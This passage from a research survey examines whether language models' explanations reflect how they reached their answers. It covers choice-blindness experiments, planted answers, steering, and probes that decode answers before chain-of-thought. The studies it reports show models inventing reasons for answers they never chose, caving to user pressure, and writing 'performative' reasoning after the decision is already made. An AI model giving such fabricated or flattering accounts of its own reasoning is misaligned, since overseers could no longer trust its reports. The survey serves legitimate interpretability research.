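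The four tasks in the top right do not fit answer-following either, because the model's predictions largely matched the true pattern and its stated rule did not. The rule was plausible but must have described neither the data nor the model's answers. For the ten tasks in which both the predictions and the rule were wrong, Garnelo and Czarnecki do not count how often the rule matched the predictions. The explanation therefore failed to describe the model's predictions in at least 4 of the 20 tasks and at most 14.

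Another of their results suggests why a stated rule might not match the model's predictions. On the same 20 tasks, they compared Claude's predictions with those of 252 versions of standard statistical classifiers. The closest match, a Gaussian process whose prediction for a point depended mainly on nearby labeled points, agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the points. A method that copies the class of the nearest labeled point agreed on 91.0%. If Claude's stated rule is that every point inside a certain circle belongs to one class, the rule may sound reasonable, but "points get the class of their neighbors" could describe its predictions better. This comparison covers only outputs, though, and does not show how the model computed them.

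Together with the toxicity results, this suggests that agreement depends on what the explanation has to cover. A model can easily give a reason that supports one label, but it is much less reliable at stating a rule that reproduces dozens of its own decisions.

### How words in the input shape explanations

Other parts of the context besides the answer also affect an explanation. Patil (2025), in *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*, studied the role of individual words. Patil had DeepSeek-R1 classify texts from four datasets and explain its labels. Patil also trained a logistic regression classifier, a much simpler model that gives each word or pair of words a weight for or against each class. For every text, Patil took the five most influential words or pairs and checked how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

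A word with a positive weight counts as supporting a class, and a word with a negative weight counts as opposing it. Averaged over texts, the explanations mentioned the following shares of these words, counting only exact matches:

| Dataset | Supporting words, when DeepSeek-R1 was right | Supporting words, when it was wrong | Opposing words, when it was right | Opposing words, when it was wrong |
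|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries (15 types) | 52% | 30% | 13% | 22% |
| News topics | 53% | 48% | 16% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 37% | 25% | 18% | 22% |
| Emotions in online comments | 42% | 35% | 37% | 35% |

In the first three datasets, explanations of right answers contained more supporting words and fewer opposing words than explanations of wrong answers. Patil calls this the support–contra asymmetry. The asymmetry also appeared with a different simple classifier and when Patil used the top three or seven words. For emotions, the difference in opposing words was too small to distinguish from chance.

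Explanations of wrong answers mention more opposing evidence, which could conflict with answer-following, depending on which class the words oppose. Some passages in the paper refer to the predicted label and others to the true one. In the more specific account of the method, it scores words against the class that the simple classifier itself predicts.

Suppose that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels a film review "negative" and cites the thin plot, while the simple classifier correctly predicts "positive". "Thin" counts as an opposing word because it is evidence against "positive", even though it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer. It would also count as opposing if words were scored against the gold label. More opposing words would mean that the model was citing evidence against its own answer only if Patil had scored words against DeepSeek-R1's label. Given the method as described, we would therefore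 expect the asymmetry if explanations follow the model's answer.

The simple classifier also makes mistakes, and it may sometimes make the same one as DeepSeek-R1. If it also predicted "negative", "thin" would count as a supporting word. This could be one reason why explanations of wrong answers still mentioned more supporting than opposing words in the first three datasets. Separate results for texts that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and the simple classifier got right would be easier to interpret.

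Patil concludes that explanations are systematically related to evidence in the input rather than unconstrained stories, and the data support this. DeepSeek-R1 often used words from the text that were useful for classifying it, which fits the objection that the same features can shape both the answer and the explanation. But someone who saw only the review and the word "negative" would probably mention the thin plot too. Patil therefore describes the scores as a comparison with outside evidence, not a direct measure of faithfulness to the model's process.

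### Explanations written for the gold label

Nghiem and colleagues also supplied the gold label when they wanted people to compare the two models' explanations. For each of 384 posts, they gave both models the label and its definition and asked for an explanation. In 42 cases (11%), the models still gave a different label, which the researchers attribute to habits from earlier training. The supplied label thus strongly influenced the models but did not always override their own classification.

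Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used gold labels (the correct answers) to improve prompts for in-context learning, which means showing a model a few solved examples before asking it a new question. As examples, they picked six questions that the model had previously answered incorrectly and included the correct answer and an explanation with each. When the explanations were to come from the model itself, they discarded the ones it had written for its wrong answers and had it write new ones from the gold labels.

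They also tested the discarded explanations. Averaged across four models and six sets of questions, the explanations written from the gold label led to better results on new questions. This makes sense, because an explanation that argues for a wrong answer is a poor guide to reaching the right one.

These explanations are more useful, but that does not make them more faithful. They do not explain how the model reached its wrong answers, just as an argument for "positive" does not explain why the model answered "negative".

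Dhaini and colleagues also found that explanations from other models often helped a model more than its own did. On a sarcasm recognition test, the four models averaged 59% with examples alone, 56% with their own explanations added and 81% with explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini. O3-mini had no access to how the four models reached their answers, so its explanations must have helped for some other reason, such as describing the task well.

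The researchers scored the models' own explanations for faithfulness. One of their two measures, adapted from Madsen and colleagues, edits an explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model then switches to that answer. This tests whether the text can steer the model, so an explanation written from the gold label could easily pass without revealing anything about the original mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring examples raised accuracy by only about one percentage point over choosing at random.

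Developers also supply the answer when they want a model to write out full solutions as training data for other models. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this practice. The model receives a question and a finished answer and writes reasoning that leads from one to the other. A student model then learns from that reasoning, but must answer new questions without seeing the answer first.

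Peng and colleagues wanted to know how much the reasoning depends on the answer. The simplest of their three measures counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning. Another, trajectory anchoring, compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in the context. With Q for the question, A for the answer, R for the reasoning and r_t for its tokens, it is:

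A_traj = (1/|R|) Σ_t [H(r_t | Q, r_1, …, r_(t−1)) − H(r_t | Q, A, r_1, …, r_(t−1))]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a model explaining the film review gives a probability of 0.5 each to mentioning the plot and mentioning the reviewer's fascination. The entropy is 1 bit. If adding the answer "negative" to the context changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the answer has removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty at that point in the explanation.

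The third measure, probabilistic anchoring, runs in the other direction and calculates how much easier the reasoning makes it to predict the answer. Writing ℓ for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, it is:

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)]

If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.45 from the review alone and 0.9 after reading the reasoning, the score is 0.87. Good reasoning should make its conclusion more predictable, so a high score is not necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore compared their results with two extremes, reasoning written without the answer and a copy of the answer itself.

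Peng and colleagues ran these tests with a small Qwen model, using questions that people had asked chatbots and answers that a larger Qwen model had prepared. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end, an obvious way to make its reasoning more independent, reduced the number of words it took from the answer. But it also increased trajectory anchoring, meaning that the answer had more influence on what the model wrote. They compare this to a person who tries not to think of something and has to keep it in mind to avoid it. The entropy measure shows that the dependence increased, but it doesn't test this explanation.

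In an alternative that worked better, the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then used it to write the reasoning. This lowered all three measures. Training models on reasoning in this format improved performance by up to 10 points over training on reasoning that hid the answer.

None of these changes could make the reasoning faithful to the process that produced the answer, because a different model had already written the answer. At best, the reasoning resembles reasoning that could have led to that answer. The experiments also supplied only answers the researchers considered good, so they do not show whether a model relies more on a supplied answer when that answer is wrong.

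Someone could also reveal the gold label after the model has answered, so that both answers are in the context. The model might then write, "I answered 'negative' because I gave too much weight to the thin plot." The gold label shows that the answer was wrong but not why the model gave it, so this explanation could sound faithful without being faithful. Someone who saw only the review, the wrong answer and the gold label could write the same sentence.

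## Reasons given for answers the model did not choose

An explanation can depend on a model's answer and still describe what produced that answer, so the dependence alone does not show that the explanation is wrong. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by swapping the answer. Suppose a model labels a film review "negative", and a researcher then tells it that it answered "positive" and asks why. If the model replies that it chose "positive" because the reviewer could not look away, that reason cannot have produced the choice, since the model never chose "positive". The researcher knows this without examining the model's internal state.

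The reply may still be partly right. The reviewer did write the remark, and in the earlier example it moved the model toward "positive", though not enough to make that the more likely answer. Only the claim that the remark led the model to choose "positive" must be false.

A model that invents reasons for an answer it never gave could still report its real reasons for the answers it did give, so a swap is also limited evidence about ordinary explanations. But if people or models justify a substituted answer as fluently as a real one, fluent, sensible reasons are not evidence that those reasons led to the answer.

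### Choice blindness in people

Psychologists have studied this problem in people. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment reported by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position. Instead, they cited differences between the stockings that did not exist and so cannot have affected the choice.

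Nisbett and Wilson's participants were explaining choices they had actually made. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In later studies of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

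Wu ran a similar experiment on preference annotation, in which AI companies pay people to compare two chatbot replies and use their preferences to train the model. Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better reply in 20 pairs. For half of the pairs, participants then saw a second page with one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. On four of these ten pages, the reply shown was the one the participant had just rejected. The page did not include the other reply or any letter identifying the choice, so participants had to rely on memory.

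Participants missed the swap in 91% of the 200 trials (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four swaps. Their justifications for the substituted replies were about as long as those for their genuine replies and took about as long to write.

One pair of replies addressed why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the reply that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness.

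The 91% probably overstates how often people were unaware. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that they had not selected the reply, so criticizing the displayed reply was not enough. 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine people who had flagged no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. Some may have noticed at the time and chosen not to mention it. The comparisons were also difficult. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, so many may not have had a strong preference to remember.

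Wu had language models sort the justifications by which reply they drew on, then checked the results by hand. Some drew on the displayed substitute, some described the reply the participant had originally chosen, and some were too vague to place. When participants described their original choice, whatever had led to that choice seems to have carried over into their reasons for the false one. This resembles the earlier objection that the features behind a language model's answer may also shape its explanation.

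### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

A participant in a choice blindness experiment has only a memory of the choice, while a language model has a written record of its answer in its context. A researcher can therefore swap the model's answer in two ways, neither of which quite matches the human experiment.

One way to get a model to explain an answer it did not choose is to replace "negative" with "positive" in the model's own turn. As with any prefilled answer, the model then explains "positive" as if it had generated the word itself, so we cannot tell from its reasons who picked the word.

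The other way is to leave the model's earlier answer unchanged and misreport it in the next message. The model can then catch the error by checking its earlier turn. Wu tested this on 15 models released in 2024 and 2025, including versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model read 200 pairs of replies, chose A or B for each pair and gave its reasons. If it had chosen B, the next message began, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to elaborate. A control condition used the same wording with the correct letter.

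With their own reasons in the context, nine of the 15 models accepted the user's false report in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Most of the models therefore nearly always corrected the user instead of justifying the reply they had rejected.

Wu describes a pilot study in which DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false reports of its choices. In the case it missed, it had chosen B because B tried to steer the discussion toward practical steps, and it had called A unhelpful and repetitive. When the user claimed that it had preferred A, it wrote that A was focused, clear and relevant, and that B introduced a confusing tangent. The second explanation contradicts the first, and it cannot describe how the model chose A, because the model had chosen B.

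Wu repeated the experiment with only a letter, and no reasons, in the model's first turn. Acceptance rose significantly in four models and fell in one, while six models caught nearly every false report in both versions. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of false reports to accepting 51.7%. Wu's abstract describes a rise from near zero to over 50%, which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the six models that hardly changed.

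The letter alone still gave DeepSeek-R1 enough information to tell that the user was wrong. Wu suggests that some models compare the user's claim with the text of their earlier reasons, while others go back to the two original replies. DeepSeek-R1 also writes a chain of thought before it answers, and Wu removed this text. In the letter-only version, the context therefore contained no record of why the model had made its choice.

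A model might also notice the error and answer the question anyway, as some of the human participants may have done. The acceptance rate counts these cases together with those in which the model did not notice the error. In both cases, the model still gives reasons for a choice it did not make.

Wu concludes that models detect swaps by shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring. The letter-only results support this for the four models that got worse. But checking the transcript is a sensible way to find out what one said, and a person would do the same. A high detection rate shows that a model can determine which answer it gave, which is much easier than determining why.

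Models also accepted false reports more often when their initial preference was what Wu calls weak. This would fit the film review, where a model close to a tie has almost as much to say for either label. However, Wu classified a preference as weak if the model had picked the reply that the dataset's human annotators rejected. In those trials, the false report attributed the annotators' preferred reply to the model, so the model could have accepted the report because that reply was better, even if its original preference had been strong. The model's own token probabilities would measure the strength of its preference more directly.

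In another condition, Wu applied social pressure by having the user report the model's choice correctly, then write that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across 13 models. Wu excluded the other two because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false report. Models that almost always corrected a calm false report usually abandoned the same preference when a user disagreed with it.

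This figure is close to the 91% of swaps that people missed, but it measures something different. The user openly asked the model to reconsider, so a model that changed its answer was making a new choice. Any reasons it gave, even poor ones, were for a choice it had actually made. The result belongs with research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users.

### A secret choice that never took place

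Wu's models had chosen one of the two replies, but Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked models about a choice they had not made. The prompt told two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov's program wrote "DONE" into the model's turn, and the user later asked which option the model had chosen.

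No run contained a secret choice of its own, because every run had the same tokens, and therefore the same internal state, until the model answered the final question. If the model answers "3" in one run and "7" in another, the difference arises when the decoder samples that answer. The models' answers were spread across the ten options.

This reasoning has limits, and Shkolnikov points out some of them. A model might strongly favor a certain number whenever someone asks, but that preference would be the same in every run, so it would not be a choice made in a particular run. The reasoning also would not apply to a model that wrote a chain of thought before "DONE", because the model could name an option there and refer back to it.

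The two models reliably recalled a secret choice when the prompt stated one. When the prompt included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they later gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. Each option was paired with a two-digit number, and when Shkolnikov asked for that number, both models gave the right one in all 160 cases.

Shkolnikov then let the decoder sample a choice and left it in the conversation. Afterwards, the models' preferred answer matched the sampled choice in about 99% of continuations. The models also explained the sampled choice when the user asked, "Why did you choose that option?" and required a sentence beginning "I chose index N because", with the number filled in. A model that drew 7 explained why it chose 7, although in another run it might have drawn 3 and explained that. In another control, the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason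 for it, that the option had an even number, and the models repeated that reason.

Shkolnikov gives no percentage for the explanations. The scoring used only the number in the required opening, so it recorded which option a model explained but not the reasons it gave. The swap argument does not depend on those reasons, though, because no reason can have produced a secret choice that did not exist.

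The reason a model gives for a secret choice it never made could still explain its later answer. Suppose the model says it chose 7 because people often think of 7 as lucky. That association may have raised the probability of "7" when the user asked for the number. The explanation would then be right about why the model named 7 but wrong about the earlier, secret choice. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or a later reason for it, as evidence that the choice or reason already existed.

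Researchers as well as users can make this mistake. Shkolnikov describes an earlier study in which researchers repeatedly asked models about a secret the models were supposedly keeping, and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov's models produced similar changes when they had no established choice, but the changes almost disappeared once they had one.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has described an informal example. When first asked for its second-favorite animal, a chatbot tends to name the octopus. When then asked for its favorite, it tends to name corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens. It then denies that it would have named the octopus if asked for its favorite first, although the octopus is a common answer to that question.

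The first answer puts the octopus in second place, so the chatbot has to name another animal for first place, and its account of its preferences fits the ranking created by the question order. This is a casual test, and the mix of animals depends on which models people try. But the chatbot's denial is a claim about what it would have done, and anyone can check it by asking the questions in the other order in a new conversation.

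### Whether it matters whose answer it is

In all these cases, someone attributes an answer to the model, or the model's own turn contains it. An answer might have the same effect if it were in the context but not presented as the model's. People tend to favor an option more once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues looked for the same bias in language models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025).

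The main experiments used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then either showed this answer or replaced it with "xx", and gave the model a chance to change it. The prompt also described another language model with a stated accuracy, which might agree, disagree or give no advice. This adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set its answers.

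In one variation, the researchers invented the cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. In another, they told the model that the displayed answer came from a different language model of similar size. The table lists how often the final answer differed from the first one, averaged over the kinds of advice.

| Version of the experiment | Changed when the first answer was hidden | Changed when it was visible |
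|---|---|---|
| Real cities, answer credited to the model itself | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, answer credited to the model itself | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The model was much less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer, and it never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Its confidence almost perfectly matched an ideal observer's when the answer was hidden, but was about 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible. When the answer supposedly came from another model, the effect on changes of mind was small and not statistically significant.

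This is the reverse of what the evidence would justify. A model's one-word answer comes from knowledge it still has, so seeing that answer again gives it no new information, while another model's answer is at least a second opinion.

Kumaran and colleagues used invented cities to test whether the bias arises because text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. This does not seem to be the cause, since the bias was about as strong when all the relevant facts were in the context. To check whether the model was simply copying its earlier answer, they also asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it could always get right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one.

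This is a swap of the first kind, in which the researchers edit the record. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own right answers. A model therefore does not necessarily keep a planted answer that it can easily check. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also preferred their own visible answers on the latitude questions.

More recent models seem less sensitive to who an answer is attributed to. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. In separate trials, they then told each model that the model itself, the user or another AI system had previously chosen a different point. Moral dilemmas have no gold label, so they compared each model's new judgment only with the one it gave before the intervention. They counted a model as adopting the planted position if it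 now gave that position a higher probability than its original choice.

| Model | Adopted it when credited to the model itself | When credited to the user | When credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The other five models, including GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5, adopted a position presented as their own previous answer only 12% to 42% of the time. All five still did so 5 to 27 percentage points more often than they adopted a position credited to another AI.

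The planted position came with the phrase "Note that your previous answer was". To find out which part of this wording had the effect, Wang and Koch tested the phrase with and without "Note that" and with and without "your", using 20 dilemmas and four models. In the pooled results, "your" made a significant difference, while removing "Note that" from the full phrase did not.

The models differed, however. Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the position about a third of the time whenever the wording included "your", and 10% of the time when it included neither "your" nor "Note that". GPT-4o adopted it in 81% of trials with the full phrase, 24% with "your" alone and 13% with "Note that" alone. The wording made little difference to GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini. The conclusion that the effect depends on the word "your" is therefore based on two of the four models.

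After models adopted a planted position, Wang and Koch also challenged them with an argument for the models' original judgment. Seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of the adopted positions, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. In models with enough cases to compare, it no longer mattered who had supposedly held the position first. However, the prompt repeated the planted position along with the challenge, so the models did not have to maintain it without a reminder.

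Attributing an argument to a model can also turn it against an answer it actually gave. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument for one of the wrong options and asked the question again. The same model had written this argument earlier, when instructed to defend that option. In one condition the argument was anonymous, and in the other it came with a note saying that the model had produced the reasoning itself when answering the same question.

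Every model abandoned its right answer more often when a note credited the opposing argument to the model itself. The average rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. The increase was smallest for Llama 3.1 8B (0.5 points), which already abandoned its answer almost every time, and largest for a small Qwen model (18.7 points). GPT-5.1 went from 23.4% to 30.4%. The model's right answer was in the context throughout, so with the note, the model saw both that answer and the argument against it presented as its own. Without the note, the argument was anonymous, so crediting it to some other named source might also have made it more persuasive.

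### From answers to explanations

These experiments changed several words or sentences at a time. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, changed only a single token, which is the clean replacement of an answer that was missing from the throw-in example in Agarwal and colleagues. Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into a model's own turn as the answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" The user then asked a different question about the same subject, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. Armstrong measured how the planted answer affected the log-odds of the next one:

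κ = ln [P(Yes) / P(No)] after a planted "Yes" − ln [P(Yes) / P(No)] after a planted "No"

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 for the second question if the first answer was "Yes", and 0.45 if it was "No". Then κ is 0.41 − (−0.20), or 0.61. κ is positive when the second answer moves in the same direction as the first and negative when it moves in the opposite direction.

Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the planted answer affected all 22 open-weight models that Armstrong tested. It changed the probability of "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of them, and by 71 points in the other, a very small Qwen model.

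The direction was much less predictable. Depending on the model, the second answer moved in the same direction as the first in 12% to 100% of pairs. In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, it moved in the opposite direction more often than not. For one of them, a version of Qwen3, the share of pairs that moved in the same direction rose from 12% to 81% when the prompt asked it to act as a helpful assistant rather than someone answering a survey.

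A shift in the opposite direction is not necessarily inconsistent, since a model that has called chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Still, the results show that a planted answer does not simply make a model repeat itself. Armstrong removed most of the effect by editing the models' internal activations, which suggests that the planted token influences later computation. But the experiment did not compare answers in the model's own turn with answers attributed to someone else, so it does not test whether it matters whose answer it is.

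The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Wang and Koch, Nikeghbal and colleagues, and Armstrong measured answers or confidence, not the reasons models give, so any conclusion about explanations has to be inferred. The inference is reasonable, though limited, because a model generates its explanation with its answer in the context, just as it generates a second answer with the first one there. If seeing its own answer makes a model overconfident, it might also make the model mention less of the opposing evidence.

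The finding about ownership may not carry over, though. If a user asks why another model called the film review negative, a helpful reply will mention the thin plot, because the user asked for reasons that favor "negative". A model can therefore argue for an answer without favoring it. Attributing the answer to someone else might have little effect on which label the explanation supports, but it could make the model more likely to add that the reviewer could not look away and that "positive" fits the review better.

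## Whether writing the explanation before the answer helps

If explanations agree with the answer already in the context, an obvious remedy is to ask for the explanation first. The model then samples the explanation from p(e | x), which does not depend on a predicted answer, and samples the answer from p(ŷ | x, e).

In the film example, a model that explains first cannot output "negative" almost by chance and then justify it. But the decoder also samples the explanation's opening words, which influence the answer, so chance still affects the result at an earlier token.

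The remedy also assumes that the model has not already settled on an answer internally. Wiegreffe and colleagues doubted this in 2020, arguing that a model needs an implicit label before it has anything to explain. If the model's internal state strongly favors "negative" before it writes anything, its explanation could be as one-sided as if "negative" were already in the context.

### Reading the answer in advance

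Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested this assumption on five small models from the 2024 Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the model then wrote a chain of thought followed by its answer.

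The researchers recorded the model's activations (the numbers that its layers compute) at that final colon, before any reasoning existed. Using 500 training questions, they averaged the activations that preceded "yes" answers, did the same for "no" answers, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = m_yes − m_no

The result, v, is a linear probe. The probe's score for a new question is the cosine similarity between v and the activations at the colon, and a high score predicts "yes". Options A and B appeared in random order, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

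Cox and colleagues report the probe's success as an AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model went on to answer "yes" than to a random question it went on to answer "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

They also took 50 correct answers per model and task and replaced the reasoning, once with an ellipsis and once with a lightly edited copy that implied the opposite answer. The model then answered again. The table gives averages over the five models, except for the AUC, where it gives the range.

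| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC | Answers that changed when the reasoning was removed | Answers that changed when the reasoning implied the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.99–1.00 | 7% | 68% |
| Acceptable social behavior | 86% | 86% | 0.99–1.00 | 1% | 18% |
| Plausible sports events | 72% | 82% | 0.81–0.96 | 24% | 36% |
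| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.69–0.88 | 6% | 32% |

On two of the tasks, a probe could predict the models' answers almost perfectly before they wrote any reasoning. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning raised the models' accuracy by about ten points. This suggests that the models worked out part of the answer in the text.

The probe tracked the models' own answers rather than the gold labels. On anachronisms, the smallest Qwen model was right only 67% of the time when it reasoned first, so a probe that detected only the gold label would have matched its answers about two-thirds of the time. The probe's AUC for this model was 0.99, which means it also predicted the mistakes the model was about to make.

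The probe shows which answer the model is heading for, but not how easily contrary reasoning can change that answer. It was equally accurate on questions about anachronisms and social behavior, yet contrary reasoning overturned 68% of the answers about anachronisms and only 18% of those about social behavior.

### Pushing the model toward another answer

A probe can predict an answer without having found anything that causes it. To test for a causal role, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of v to the activations at every token that the model generated:

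h′_t = h_t + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". The researchers pushed the model toward the wrong answer, with increasing force, on questions it had answered correctly. As a control, they pushed it equally hard in random directions at right angles to v.

Pushing along v changed the answer in more than half of cases. Random pushes serve as the control, because a model too disrupted to work out the answer would guess, and a guess between two options is wrong half the time. The random pushes tended to level off at changing around 50% of answers. Pushing along v always changed more, and the gap was widest in the two largest models, whose answers mostly stayed the same under random pushes.

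GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, then sorted the reasoning that accompanied the changed answers. It judged whether any premise was false and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Cox and colleagues had it classify a random sample of 200 cases twice to check its consistency, and the first pass gives a rough idea of how common each type was:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
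|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning: 5 | Non-entailment: 40 |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation: 47 | Hallucination: 108 |

On the second pass, GPT-5-mini gave the same label in 81.5% of cases. The few cases labeled "sound" must be classification errors, since every answer in the sample was wrong.

In one confabulation, a model that had disapproved of "telling on people" now approved of it, explaining that it is also known as whistleblowing and helps protect others. In a case of non-entailment, a model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. But more than half of the sample was hallucination, in which the reasoning was false and failed to support the answer. Hallucinations became more common as the researchers pushed the model harder, so much of the reasoning seems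 to have broken down instead of adapting to the new answer.

The confabulations look like explanations that follow the answer, even though the context contains no answer. The researchers know that the push changed the answer, but the model wrote that the reason was whistleblowing. However, the push may have first led the model to write the false claim about whistleblowing, and the model may then have drawn its answer from that claim. If so, the claim did help to produce the answer. Cox and colleagues reply that in the non-entailment cases the answer changed although the written premises did not support it, so the push must have affected the answer by some means other than the text. That reply covers only those cases. They also acknowledge that they kept pushing while the model wrote the answer, which could have changed the final token directly. Stopping the push just before the answer would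 distinguish an effect through the text from a direct effect on the final token.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a similar effect in three model families. It locates a "correctness direction" at the end of each answer option, where the model seems to represent how likely that option is to be right. Steering models along this direction made them invent reasoning for whichever option the researchers had chosen. The effect was weaker for questions that require step-by-step mathematics, consistent with the probe's poor results on logical deduction.

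*Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a LessWrong post, points out that a correctness score at the end of each option cannot be the whole mechanism. A model that reads from left to right has not seen the later options when it finishes reading the first. If the question asks which of four numbers is the largest, the model cannot yet tell at the end of option A whether A is correct.

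Both sets of results come mainly from models that explain themselves briefly when asked to. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, may differ. When Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the probe exceeded an AUC of 0.9 only on anachronisms, and pushing along v changed hardly more answers than random pushes. They suggest that such a model decides more as it writes. Their way of pushing may also not work well on this model.

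### Cutting the reasoning short

A cruder method needs no access to activations. In forced answer completion, a researcher interrupts the model partway through its reasoning and makes it answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence. They let the model finish its reasoning, cut the text after sentence i, added the marker that ends the reasoning and the first words of an answer, and recorded what the model answered. This gives a sequence of answers, from A_0 with no reasoning to A_n with all of it. The last change of mind comes at:

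t* = max { i : A_i ≠ A_(i+1) }

If the answers for the film review were negative, negative, positive, negative, negative, then t* is 2, because the last change is between A_2 and A_3. If no answer ever changes, the researchers set t* to −1.

They tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS 20B, which they ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same from beginning to end.

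| Task | Qwen3-4B | Range over all six setups |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 87.3–99.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 50.3–67.9% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 53.5–88.4% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 19.4% | 8.0–31.2% |

Datta and colleagues stress that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. The average hides large differences between tasks. For choosing a tool, the reasoning almost never affected the choice. In mathematics, the answer changed at least once in about four cases out of five. (The 32% also seems to leave out brief changes that the model soon reversed.)

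The text after a model's last change of answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last change can be identified only once the reasoning is over. Suppose a model writes 20 sentences and each has an independent 10% chance of changing its answer. On average, about eight sentences would follow the last change, even though each of them was as likely to change the answer as any other sentence. Datta and colleagues found that on three much harder tests, including competition mathematics, roughly a third to two-thirds of the reasoning came after the last change. A model still working on the problem could produce figures in that range.

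Better evidence comes from stopping the reasoning early. The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the model's current answer would be its final one, and ended the reasoning when the probe was confident. For Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. In mathematics, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about four points. Much of the text therefore made no difference to the answer, and the probe could detect this from inside the model while it was still writing.

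*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers with two other measures in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. One was a probe that combined activations from all the text so far. The other was a second language model that read the text and reported an answer only once the reasoning pointed to one. If the probe can identify the final answer long before the second model can, the reasoning model is writing as though it were undecided when it is not, which the paper calls performative reasoning.

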